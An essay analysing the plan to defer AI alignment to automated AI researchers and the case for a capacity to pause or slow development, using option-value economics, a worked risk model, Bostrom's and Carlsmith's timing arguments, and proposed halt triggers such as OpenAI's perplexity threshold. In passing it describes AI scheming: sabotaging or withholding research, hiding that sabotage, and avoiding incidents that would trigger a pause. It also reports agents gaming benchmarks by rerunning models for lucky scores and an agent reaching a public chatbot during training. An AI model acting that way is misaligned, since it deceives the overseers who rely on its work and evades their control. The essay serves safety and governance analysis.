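# Deferring AI alignment and the capacity to pause or slow AI development

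## What it means to defer alignment, and why stopping matters to the plan

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty comes from that last case, because developers now shape their models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they preferred. If raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, their ratings are not useful for training. OpenAI conceded in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that people will not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that its techniques would therefore not scale to such systems.

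The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems in existence and the work that extends them. Advancing it takes research and compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. AI systems already do part of the research. If they come to do most of it, each generation of models could help to produce a more capable one, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up capability research, and in the other, it speeds up safety research, if people can use it safely. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, but writes in his own name.) He most fears a scenario where the first loop runs at machine speed while the second still depends on "slow, scarce humans".

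### Deferral as developers practise it

Deferring alignment is one answer to that worry. A developer keeps building more capable AI and leaves the hardest alignment problems to future tools, mainly AI systems that do research, while its current staff work on the flaws in current models.

In 2023 OpenAI made this an explicit programme. Its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of compute, and use it to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then and gave it four years, until July 2027.

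OpenAI now has a broader target, which it describes in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would advance deep learning as well as alignment. The company claims to have reached an earlier milestone, a "research intern" that handles well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. Because the full researcher would also speed up deep learning, the system meant to help solve the alignment problem would make that problem arrive sooner. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach aligned, full recursive self-improvement safely, and writes that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

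People at Anthropic have reasoned similarly. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher there, wrote in *The Checklist* that if adequate safeguards exist for the most powerful systems, it will probably be because of an earlier surge of AI-accelerated safety research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) starts from the question of how alignment can keep up with models that already help develop their successors.

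The best case for the approach is Carlsmith's. He defines an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a term he takes from Leike) as AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. An aligned superintelligence would meet that definition, so an MVP cannot be harder to build than one. And if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also do it with an MVP's help, probably faster. Anyone who thinks people could succeed alone should therefore think they could succeed with this help, and they may be able to succeed with it even if they could not alone. The argument seems right about which approach to take, but it doesn't establish how long the work would take or what else would happen in the meantime.

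Carlsmith himself sees several ways the plan could fail. People may be unable to tell good automated research from bad. The AI may scheme, meaning covertly seek power for itself, and so sabotage the research or withhold its best ideas. Even if the automated researchers are good, there may be too little time, compute or staff to do enough with them.

### What automated alignment researchers can do so far

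*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gives some idea of how near the tools are. It tested AI agents on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the user's goal instead of pursuing the goal itself). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received scores on three to five public benchmarks, and tried again. A separate evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability. For all ten failures, the model trained with the leading method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw.

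The researchers also recruited 28 people with experience in technical AI safety and gave them up to eight hours to devise methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents got 85% of the way to a perfect score and the humans got 20%. The comparison favors the agents because only the agents could test and revise their ideas. Their figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

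Deferral requires a weaker system to help align a stronger one, and a smaller trial in the same study comes closer to this. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released model, which received Anthropic's full training, scores 72%.

How reassuring this is depends on what kind of alignment work remains. Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. In some fields, they check whether a clear metric has improved. In ordinary science, they rely mostly on experiments and mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the far future, people can only think and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. Some alignment research is conceptual. The August study is at the opposite end, because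 all ten of its failures came with benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues expect that new failures will emerge later with no benchmark to measure progress against. Others may appear only over days of autonomous work. Because these are slow to observe, alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. The researchers also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents that reran the same model hoping for a lucky score. Carlsmith hopes that a great deal of automated work with testable results will improve people's methods for checking the rest. That is plausible, but it is a second stage of research that needs additional time.

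### Safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith names three "security factors" that determine whether a society copes with a given alignment problem. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the risks of a given kind of development. Capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it.

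Carlsmith pictures all of them on a single scale of AI power. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built so far, and a safety range, which ends at the most powerful system it could build safely. The developer must keep its frontier inside that range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation locates its end, and restraint keeps the developer from going past it. Carlsmith compares this to an expedition into a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The party has a heat-lamp that melts the slime and a weak flashlight for finding it, and it must be able to stand still until the lamp has done its work. In this analogy, deferring alignment means betting that there is a much better lamp deeper in the cave.

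Methods for detecting misalignment remain weak. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment as severe as it later found.

Deferral also relies on AI becoming useful before it becomes too dangerous to use. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which people can get a great deal of good safety work from AI systems that cannot do catastrophic harm. Weaker systems are not much help, and stronger ones cannot be used safely. Better controls raise the upper limit of this range, but nobody knows how wide it is. As capabilities grow, a developer enters the range and, if nothing intervenes, passes beyond it, perhaps quickly once AI does the research. A plan to defer alignment depends on the time in between, and the way to lengthen that time is to slow or pause capability growth.

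### The argument for a capacity to halt

In numbered premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. The tools that would solve the hardest alignment problems may arrive in time, or they may come late or fail.
2. Capability grows while developers wait, partly because the tools come out of the same growth.
3. Nobody can undo some of the consequences of that growth.
4. If the tools disappoint, changing the plan means holding off further increases in capability until something better is ready.
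5. Developers who defer alignment therefore keep the freedom to reconsider only if someone can stop or slow capability growth when the time comes.

Someone could reject the first premise by arguing that alignment is easy or that automated researchers are sure to succeed. But Carlsmith thinks nobody can count on alignment being easy, and OpenAI's admissions in September give little reason for confidence in automated researchers. The second premise would fail if AI progress stalled on its own, because waiting would then be safe without any ability to pause or slow development. That might happen, but it is a strange thing to rely on in a plan that depends mainly on an automated AI researcher, which could speed up progress.

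The third premise does not hold for every mistake. Carlsmith notes that when bad evaluation spoils a capability experiment, the training run fails and the team tries again. If the safety case for a system that could escape human control is flawed, there may be no second attempt. Smaller steps can also be hard to reverse, because a company cannot recall a model once others have copied it, and researchers do not forget a method they have learned.

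One objection to the fourth premise is that a developer could respond in other ways, but most of these already involve some restraint. Moving people and compute from capability research to safety slows capability research, and building narrower, less autonomous systems means forgoing broader ones. A developer could also turn to whole brain emulation, the still hypothetical technique of running a human mind on a computer, to get faster human researchers, but Carlsmith expects most versions of this path to need significant restraint too. The remaining possibility is that extra safety work catches up while capability research continues at full pace, which would mean the tools had not fallen short.

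This argument is compatible with deferring alignment. Carlsmith wants people to try extremely hard to automate alignment research, partly because he doubts that the world will manage long pauses and faster alignment work would shorten the halt needed for safety. But he does not think it would remove the need for a halt, and he considers it extremely dangerous to do the work frantically in the middle of an intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in capability, with AI driving AI research). The argument also allows for measures short of a full stop. A pause (a temporary stop to specified capability work) or a slowdown (a reduction in the speed of growth) might provide enough time.

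### Being able to stop and deciding to stop

The capacity to halt is the standing ability to stop or slow the growth of AI capabilities when someone decides to. A person can want this ability while opposing every halt currently proposed. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calls creating this capacity "building the brakes". He finds the case for it quite strong, but allows that people may later learn things that make the kinds of restraint available in practice a bad idea on balance.

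*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, calls for the ability to pause or slow AI development but does not ask anyone to pause. The signatories warn that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They want the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

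The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* interprets the text the same way and finds that the signatories agree on little else. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

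Sutskever and Leike, who led the Superalignment team in 2023 and now work elsewhere, both signed. So did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Some of the people most invested in having AI solve alignment have endorsed the claim that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of development across the whole frontier. If they are right, the fifth step of the argument implies that developers are already deferring alignment without the collective ability to slow or pause that would make deferral prudent. A single company may still be able to slow or pause on its own, as OpenAI did when it paused part of its training in the summer of 2026. OpenAI has also committed in advance to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but this commitment does not prevent rivals from continuing.

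### The checks a plan must pass

Anyone judging a plan to defer alignment can ask the following, in this order:

1. How much is waiting worth with the ability to stop, and how much without it? The difference is the plan's option value, the extra worth that comes from being able to change course after learning more.
2. Have the people in charge agreed in advance on triggers, the observations that start a pause or slowdown, and on what work stops and what evidence restarts it?
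3. Can a company stop itself when stopping costs it money and position?
4. Can a government order a halt and enforce it?
5. Can anyone control the compute on which capability growth depends?
6. Can rivals verify each other's halt, and detect a breakout (a secret or sudden return to capability work) early enough to respond?
7. Does competition remove the will to stop, even where the means exist?
8. How long will the ability to stop last?

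## Putting a value on waiting, with and without the ability to stop

In the 1970s, economists studying land that could not be restored once built on worked out how to value a delay. Their result favours waiting before an irreversible act. AI developers who defer alignment postpone the safety work while the irreversible act goes ahead, so the result must be modified somewhat before it applies to them.

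### Option value in economics

The founding papers are Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later summarized the basic problem. Someone must decide in each of two periods whether to preserve or develop a tract of land. Development is permanent, and its future benefits are uncertain until the start of the second period. The usual cost-benefit method replaces each uncertain benefit with its average and approves the project if the total is positive. Fisher shows that this method undervalues preservation.

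Suppose that building now earns 10 in the first period and then, with equal chances, either gains 100 or loses 60 in the second. The second period is worth 20 on average, so the total is 30 and, by the usual method, building is worthwhile. An owner who waits gives up the first 10 but builds only if the news is good. Waiting is therefore worth half of 100, or 50, which is more than the 30 from building now.

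Write B₁ for the second-period benefit of developed land, B₀ for that of preserved land, and E for an average over what might happen. The option value is then

E[max(B₁, B₀)] − max(E[B₁], E[B₀])

The first term is the value of choosing after the facts are known, and the second is the value of choosing beforehand. In the example, the difference is 50 − 20 = 30. The difference can never be negative, because someone who chooses later can always make the choice they would have made earlier. It also doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

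Building immediately can be the right choice even when the option value is positive, as *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows. Traeger's rule is to build now only if the project's net present value exceeds the value of learning plus the value of simply being able to build later. In the example, that sum is 30 + 20 = 50. If the first period earned 40 instead of 10, building at once would be worth 60, so the owner should build immediately, although the value of learning is still 30.

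Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a related idea to business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. They compared an opportunity to invest with a call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. They measured how much value the freedom to postpone adds to a choice between investing now and never investing. Traeger shows that this measure can differ from the environmental economists' measure, although Fisher thought the two were equivalent. In the example, the freedom to postpone adds 20 when the first period earns 10, because it raises the best available result from 30 to 50. It adds nothing when the first period earns 40. Dixit and Pindyck's measure fits better here, because the question is how much an ability to halt adds to a plan that developers might follow anyway.

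### Why deferral is not the standard case

In AI development, raising capability corresponds to building on the land, and holding capability at its current level corresponds to preserving the land. A developer who defers alignment has already started raising capability.

In Traeger's equations, once land is developed, its value is the same whether or not the owner goes on to learn more, because the owner has no choice left that the new knowledge could improve. An AI developer who cannot halt is in the same position, since discovering that the automated researchers have failed would not change the outcome. According to Fisher, the freedom to postpone is valuable only if people learn by waiting, and the information is valuable only if they are still free to postpone.

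The comparison with land is too harsh in one respect, because capability grows in steps, and a developer who can stop after any of them makes a series of smaller decisions instead of a single permanent one. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, considers when the economists' case for holding back extends to more general investment problems, and concludes that it does if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. A working ability to halt provides that flexibility, since each new finding about the tools can then affect whether the developer takes the next step.

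The landowner's case also differs from AI development in a way that favours deferral, because the landowner learns just by waiting. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to learn as a third requirement for this kind of option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If developers stopped today, they could still learn a good deal from current models, but they would not find out how well a much more capable automated researcher performs, because someone has to build it first. The need to build it seems to me the best reason for going forward at all, and it is a reason to go forward in steps that people can stop between.

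### A worked model

A small model brings the pieces together. Its numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured any of them. Score every outcome between 0, a catastrophe, and 1, a good outcome with no delay. Then let

- g be the chance that the future tools suffice;
- r be the chance of catastrophe if they do not and development continues;
- d be the cost of halting, including the delay and any risk that remains afterwards;
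- s be the chance that people recognise the shortfall in time;
- b be the chance that a halt then works.

Without a halt, deferral ends badly only if the tools fall short and a catastrophe follows. Its value is

1 − (1 − g)r

A halt replaces the risk r with the smaller cost d, but only where the tools fall short, someone notices and the halt works. The ability to halt therefore adds

(1 − g) · s · b · (r − d)

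If g = 0.6, r = 0.5 and d = 0.1, deferral without a halt is worth 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. If people always notice a shortfall and can always stop, the halt adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. This raises the total to 0.96 and cuts the expected loss by four fifths, from 0.20 to 0.04.

The main alternative is restraint now, holding the frontier roughly where it is until alignment research catches up. Suppose this is worth 0.85. The loss of 0.15 is larger than the loss from a later halt, assuming that restraint now would last longer because researchers would have weaker tools. A developer who chooses restraint now also incurs this loss in every case, whereas one who defers incurs the loss from a halt only if the tools disappoint. Restraint now is better than deferral without a halt but worse than deferral with a perfect one. Deferral without a halt is worth 0.05 less than restraint now, and the ability to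 halt adds 0.16 × s × b, so deferral is better only if s × b exceeds 0.3125.

That standard is harder to meet than it looks, because b is the product of several probabilities. Suppose a halt needs a company willing to stop, a government able to enforce the order, control over compute, and a way to verify what rivals are doing. If each condition holds with probability 0.8, independently of the others, b is about 0.41. Let s be 0.7, which depends largely on whether people have agreed on triggers beforehand. Then s · b is about 0.287 and deferral is worth about 0.846, slightly less than restraint now.

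A gap of 0.004 between guesses is not meaningful. The useful finding is that when a plan needs four conditions to hold, the chance of all four holding is much lower than the chance of each one, even if each is fairly likely. With s still at 0.7, each condition would need a probability of about 0.82 for deferral to break even. At 0.85 each, deferral would be worth 0.858 and would be the better choice.

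The break-even point depends heavily on the other inputs. The table gives the value of s · b at which deferral matches restraint now, with d held at 0.1 and restraint at 0.85.

| Chance that the tools suffice (g) | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | no halt needed | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | no halt needed | no halt needed | no halt needed |

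For someone who expects the tools to fail and thinks continuing would probably be fatal, deferral makes sense only with a nearly perfect halt. The table slightly understates the case for deferral here, because if alignment is that hard, restraint would probably be less valuable too.

The model overstates the value of deferral because it leaves out two things. First, it ignores false alarms, in which people halt although the tools would have sufficed. If that happened in a fifth of the good cases and the halt always worked, the value of deferral would fall by 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. Second, and more seriously, it applies the same r to every shortfall, but the failures that people miss may be the most dangerous ones, since a scheming AI would try to hide its sabotage. If r were 0.4 for the 70% of shortfalls that people recognise and about 0.73 for the rest, the average would still be 0.5,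 but deferral would be worth 0.884 instead of 0.912, even if every halt worked.

### When deferral pays without a halt

The last row of the table counts against the claim that deferral is reasonable *only if* someone can halt development. At g = 0.9 and r = 0.5, deferral without the ability to stop is worth 0.95, compared with 0.85 for restraint now. If r and the value of restraint stay the same, deferral without that ability is worth more than restraint whenever g is above 0.7.

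So the strong claim is false. A developer who has good reason to expect the tools to work can sensibly defer alignment even if no one can stop capability growth, just as a person can sensibly take a good bet that they can't cancel. But the plan has no option value, because its value depends entirely on the odds at the start and the developer can't use anything they learn later to improve it. The conclusion of the numbered argument in the previous section still holds, since it was only that developers keep the freedom to reconsider if someone can stop capability growth.

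Much then depends on whether a g of 0.9 is justified. The August 2026 trial by Chen and colleagues supports some optimism about failures that come with benchmarks, but provides little evidence about the conceptual research that Carlsmith worries about. OpenAI itself declines to assume that alignment will keep pace. Uncertainty about g doesn't help the optimist's case either, because the value of deferral without a halt rises linearly with g and so depends only on g's average. Someone who gives even odds to an optimist's 0.9 and a pessimist's 0.3 should use 0.6, which leads back to the original example.

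Even at g = 0.9, a perfect halt would cut the expected loss from 0.05 to 0.01. If the loss is human extinction, that is a large gain from a precaution that people will probably never use.

### Restraint now needs brakes too

The comparison so far has unevenly assumed that a halt might fail under deferral but always works under restraint now. Holding the frontier at today's level requires much the same things as a later halt: companies must comply, governments must enforce, and rivals must be able to check on each other.

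Let c be the chance that restraint starting now would hold, and suppose that if it fails, development continues as it would under deferral without a halt. An attempt at restraint is then worth 0.80 + 0.05c. If c equals b, at 0.41, the attempt is worth about 0.82, less than the 0.846 for deferral. This reverses the earlier verdict, solely because both plans now face the same obstacles.

With s at 0.7, deferral keeps this advantage unless b falls below about 45% of c. Readers who think a halt will be nearly as feasible in a few years as it is now should therefore lean towards deferral, and those who expect it to become much less feasible should lean towards acting early. The calculation does not establish whether b will fall over time. It also leaves out second attempts, which would strengthen the case for restraint now, because people who try early and fail may be able to try again.

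Assuming that the four conditions are independent could also mislead. If they always held or failed together, b would be 0.8 and deferral would be worth 0.89. If their failures never coincided, each would block a different fifth of cases, b would be 0.2, and deferral would be worth 0.82. The conditions probably move together to some extent. A frightening incident could make companies more willing to stop, governments more willing to compel them, and rivals readier to accept inspections. It would also make the danger easier to recognise, so s and b would rise together. But if a shortfall arrived without any visible incident, all the conditions might be missing at once.

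### What a delay costs

The remaining input is d. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case that delay does great harm. He considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching also had a probability x of killing everyone, it would raise life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, meaning x is below about 97%.

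Few advocates of a pause propose never building superintelligence, so the more relevant model is the one in which Bostrom lets the launch date vary. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe from launching today, and k the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The best delay, in years, is

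t* = (1/k) · ln[ p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Waiting is worthwhile while the yearly fall in AI risk outweighs the yearly toll of ordinary deaths.

Suppose the initial risk is 50%. If safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best choice under the formula is to launch at once, because waiting barely lowers the risk. At 10% a year the best delay is about nine years, and at 50% a year it is about four, because most of the risk is soon gone. On these assumptions, a person can rationally accept the roughly 19% risk that remains after the nine-year delay.

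One of Bostrom's refinements supports deferral directly. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the system and use it to help them, then to slow as the easier problems run out, so a short pause during the fast period would achieve more than the same time spent earlier. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right, a later halt would require less sacrifice than restraint now, which is an assumption of the worked model.

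This advice depends on the ability to stop at least as much as the worked model does. Bostrom notes that safety tests are valuable only if decision makers are willing and able to act on the results. He also models the danger as arising at launch, although he acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch. If a system can cause a catastrophe while its developers are still testing it, a pause that starts when the system is ready comes too late.

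Carlsmith replies that even by this reasoning a delay of several years is probably worthwhile. He considers Bostrom's 2.5% yearly chance of death much too high and uses 0.75%, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Both figures are consistent with people having an average of 40 years left, but Bostrom assumes a constant death rate, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. Carlsmith's figure therefore gives a better estimate of deaths during a delay of a few years. Using it in Bostrom's formula extends the nine-year delay to about twenty years. That is somewhat too long, because today's population would age and its death rate would rise.

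Carlsmith also objects to leaving out future generations, which he calls "a morally glaring omission". For civilisation as a whole, the relevant risk of delay is that some other disaster, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys it first. He puts this risk at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century, rounding up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6%. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both background risks, delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. Carlsmith thinks this would be easy for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

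For example, if the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the first year of delay lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. If it starts at 5%, the reduction is half a point, which is enough to justify the delay for civilisation but not quite enough for the average living person. Carlsmith concludes that, because every year of delay has a downside, it would be a mistake to demand something like a formal proof of safety before allowing development to resume.

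In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue for his perspective as the correct one, only as one part of a more complex view. The paper also disclaims support for any particular policy. Olle Häggström nevertheless reads it as a case for acceleration, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

A d of 0.1 corresponds to the added risk of dying before the benefits arrive from about four years of delay at Bostrom's rate, or thirteen at Carlsmith's. It also corresponds to a century of background risk to civilisation. At Carlsmith's rate, a five-year halt would raise existing people's risk of dying before the benefits arrive by about 0.04, so a d of 0.1 leaves some room for harms other than delay.

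Those harms could be large. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, including by driving work into secret programmes, creating an oppressive enforcement system, and letting hardware and algorithms improve so that ending the pause leads to a sudden and dangerous jump in AI capabilities. Both he and Carlsmith also warn that the background risk may rise as weaker AI makes biological weapons easier to produce.

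A halt may also be hard to lift. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance of a ban that never ends, which would make stopping irreversible too. Suppose one halt in five became permanent, and permanence meant a loss of 0.5. The expected loss from halting would rise from 0.1 to 0.2, and deferral would need s · b above about 0.42 to match restraint worth 0.85. But restraint now would carry the same risk. If its value fell by the same amount, to 0.75, it would be worth less than deferral with no halt.

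## Deciding in advance what stops, when, and what restarts it

In the worked model, s was the chance that people recognise a shortfall in time. They can raise that chance by agreeing beforehand on what would count as a shortfall and what work would then stop. They also need to agree on how the halt ends, or opponents will reasonably suspect that a temporary measure is permanent.

### The activities a halt could cover

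A halt could apply to any of several activities in AI development, and its effect depends on which ones continue. The most expensive stage of building a frontier model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. Developers then use reinforcement learning and other techniques to teach it to reason, follow instructions and use tools. They can use the finished model for their own AI research, and they may release it to customers. Meanwhile, researchers look for better algorithms, which let later models achieve more with the same compute.

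A halt on pretraining alone would let developers keep improving the models they already have, possibly by a lot. The AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that by OpenAI's own measurements, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from training done after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason before answering. If that is right, a freeze on pretraining in 2023 would have prevented little of that progress.

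Stopping only reinforcement learning has the opposite weakness. Pretraining creates abilities that later training draws out, so developers would accumulate models with unused abilities and could draw those abilities out quickly once the halt ended.

A ban on outside release would do even less to slow capability growth. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are unreleased. Such a ban would cost a company revenue and protect the public from misuse, but it would also hide progress from outsiders. Restricting the internal use of models for capability research would target capability growth more directly, because recursive self-improvement depends on that use. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a mild version of this restriction.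 For 14 days after training a model, the company will not use it for research that expands capabilities, though safety work may go ahead.

Algorithmic research is the hardest activity to include in a halt, because it needs no conspicuous buildings or rare equipment, and leaving it out limits how long the halt can work. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a project with a tenth of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress might slow during a halt, since researchers also need compute for their experiments, but automated research could speed it up.

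### Keeping alignment research going

Someone who has deferred alignment would halt AI development to give researchers more time, and a halt that also stopped their work would waste that time. Carlsmith therefore thinks a period of restraint should mainly allow alignment research on real AI systems, including automated research. Some people distrust any such work within the current approach to AI, or fear that it will produce capability breakthroughs. They would rather use the time to enhance human researchers, but Carlsmith notes that even enhanced researchers might eventually have to study real AI systems.

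An exemption for alignment research is hard to enforce. If the agents in the August study by Chen and colleagues were given a programming benchmark instead of the deception one, they would be doing capability research with the same kind of code on the same chips. An inspector who could see only how much compute a laboratory used would not notice the change. The results of the two kinds of research also overlap, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is a more useful product.

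Regulators could confine exempt work to existing models, give it a fixed compute budget, or have outsiders review what each project is trying to improve. Confining work to existing models would rule out studying more capable systems, which was the best reason for going forward in steps. A budget limits the damage from abuse, but a small experiment can still produce a valuable idea. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident nobody was doing forbidden algorithmic research would require surveillance much more frightening than compute controls. It is more realistic to accept that some forbidden research will happen and plan for a halt of limited length. Because exempt work would continue, the halt would, strictly speaking, be a severe slowdown.

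Evaluation needs a similar exemption. In September 2026 OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. Pausing evaluation is sensible if the tests might be dangerous, but evaluation has to resume first if the decision to restart training depends on the results.

### What could set off a halt

With a capability threshold, work stops when a model reaches an agreed level on some test, such as a test of whether it can copy itself to other computers and keep running there. The threshold is known to everyone in advance and can stop work before any harm occurs. Its weakness is that someone must guess which level is dangerous, and setting it too low leads to false alarms, while setting it too high may let a dangerous model through.

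A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If developers must present one before each major step, work stops unless they can show that the step is safe. Carlsmith wants a neutral third party to judge safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. This is difficult because the judges must recognise bad arguments about a system that may be trying to mislead them.

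Incidents are the easiest trigger to recognise, and probably the most likely to persuade people who are reluctant to pause. OpenAI's September pause followed a series of security incidents, according to a TechCrunch account relayed in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In one of them, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. But this trigger requires something to go wrong first, which is acceptable only while the accidents are small, and a scheming AI would try to avoid small accidents that could trigger a pause.

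A halt could also begin when AI research speeds up by an agreed amount. This trigger suits a plan that defers alignment, because faster capability research leaves less time to show that the tools work. But the speedup is hard to measure, as METR's study of Anthropic shows.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed an industry-wide capability threshold based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

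A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Let pᵢ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came at position i. Over a text of N tokens, the model's log-perplexity is

−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ

and its perplexity is the exponential of that number. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At 0.76, the figure is 2.1.

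Those two scores come from OpenAI, which tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

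He wants developers to commit to a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which inspect the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He considers this urgent because he expects that AI could produce many rapid improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to make the full acceleration safe. He is the chief scientist of a company that is building an automated researcher partly to work on alignment, so his doubt is a strong reason to want the option of a halt.

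Perplexity has some advantages as a trigger. Developers can measure it during pretraining, so a limit could stop a run before the model is finished. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on compute would miss. A METR employee quoted by thezvi therefore considers it a better basis for pacing than compute.

Pachocki concedes, however, that reasoning before answering greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity, and that scores are hard to compare across developers. Developers use different test data and different tokenizers, the software that divides text into tokens. Microsoft could report a comparable score, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and has access to OpenAI's test data. InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own figures because they depend on its internal code.

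Pachocki has so far described the form of a trigger but has not named a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* observes. Reuters found that he had not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

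Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, added to the proposal on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first test would be whether people can still follow what a model is doing (monitorability), because OpenAI's models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

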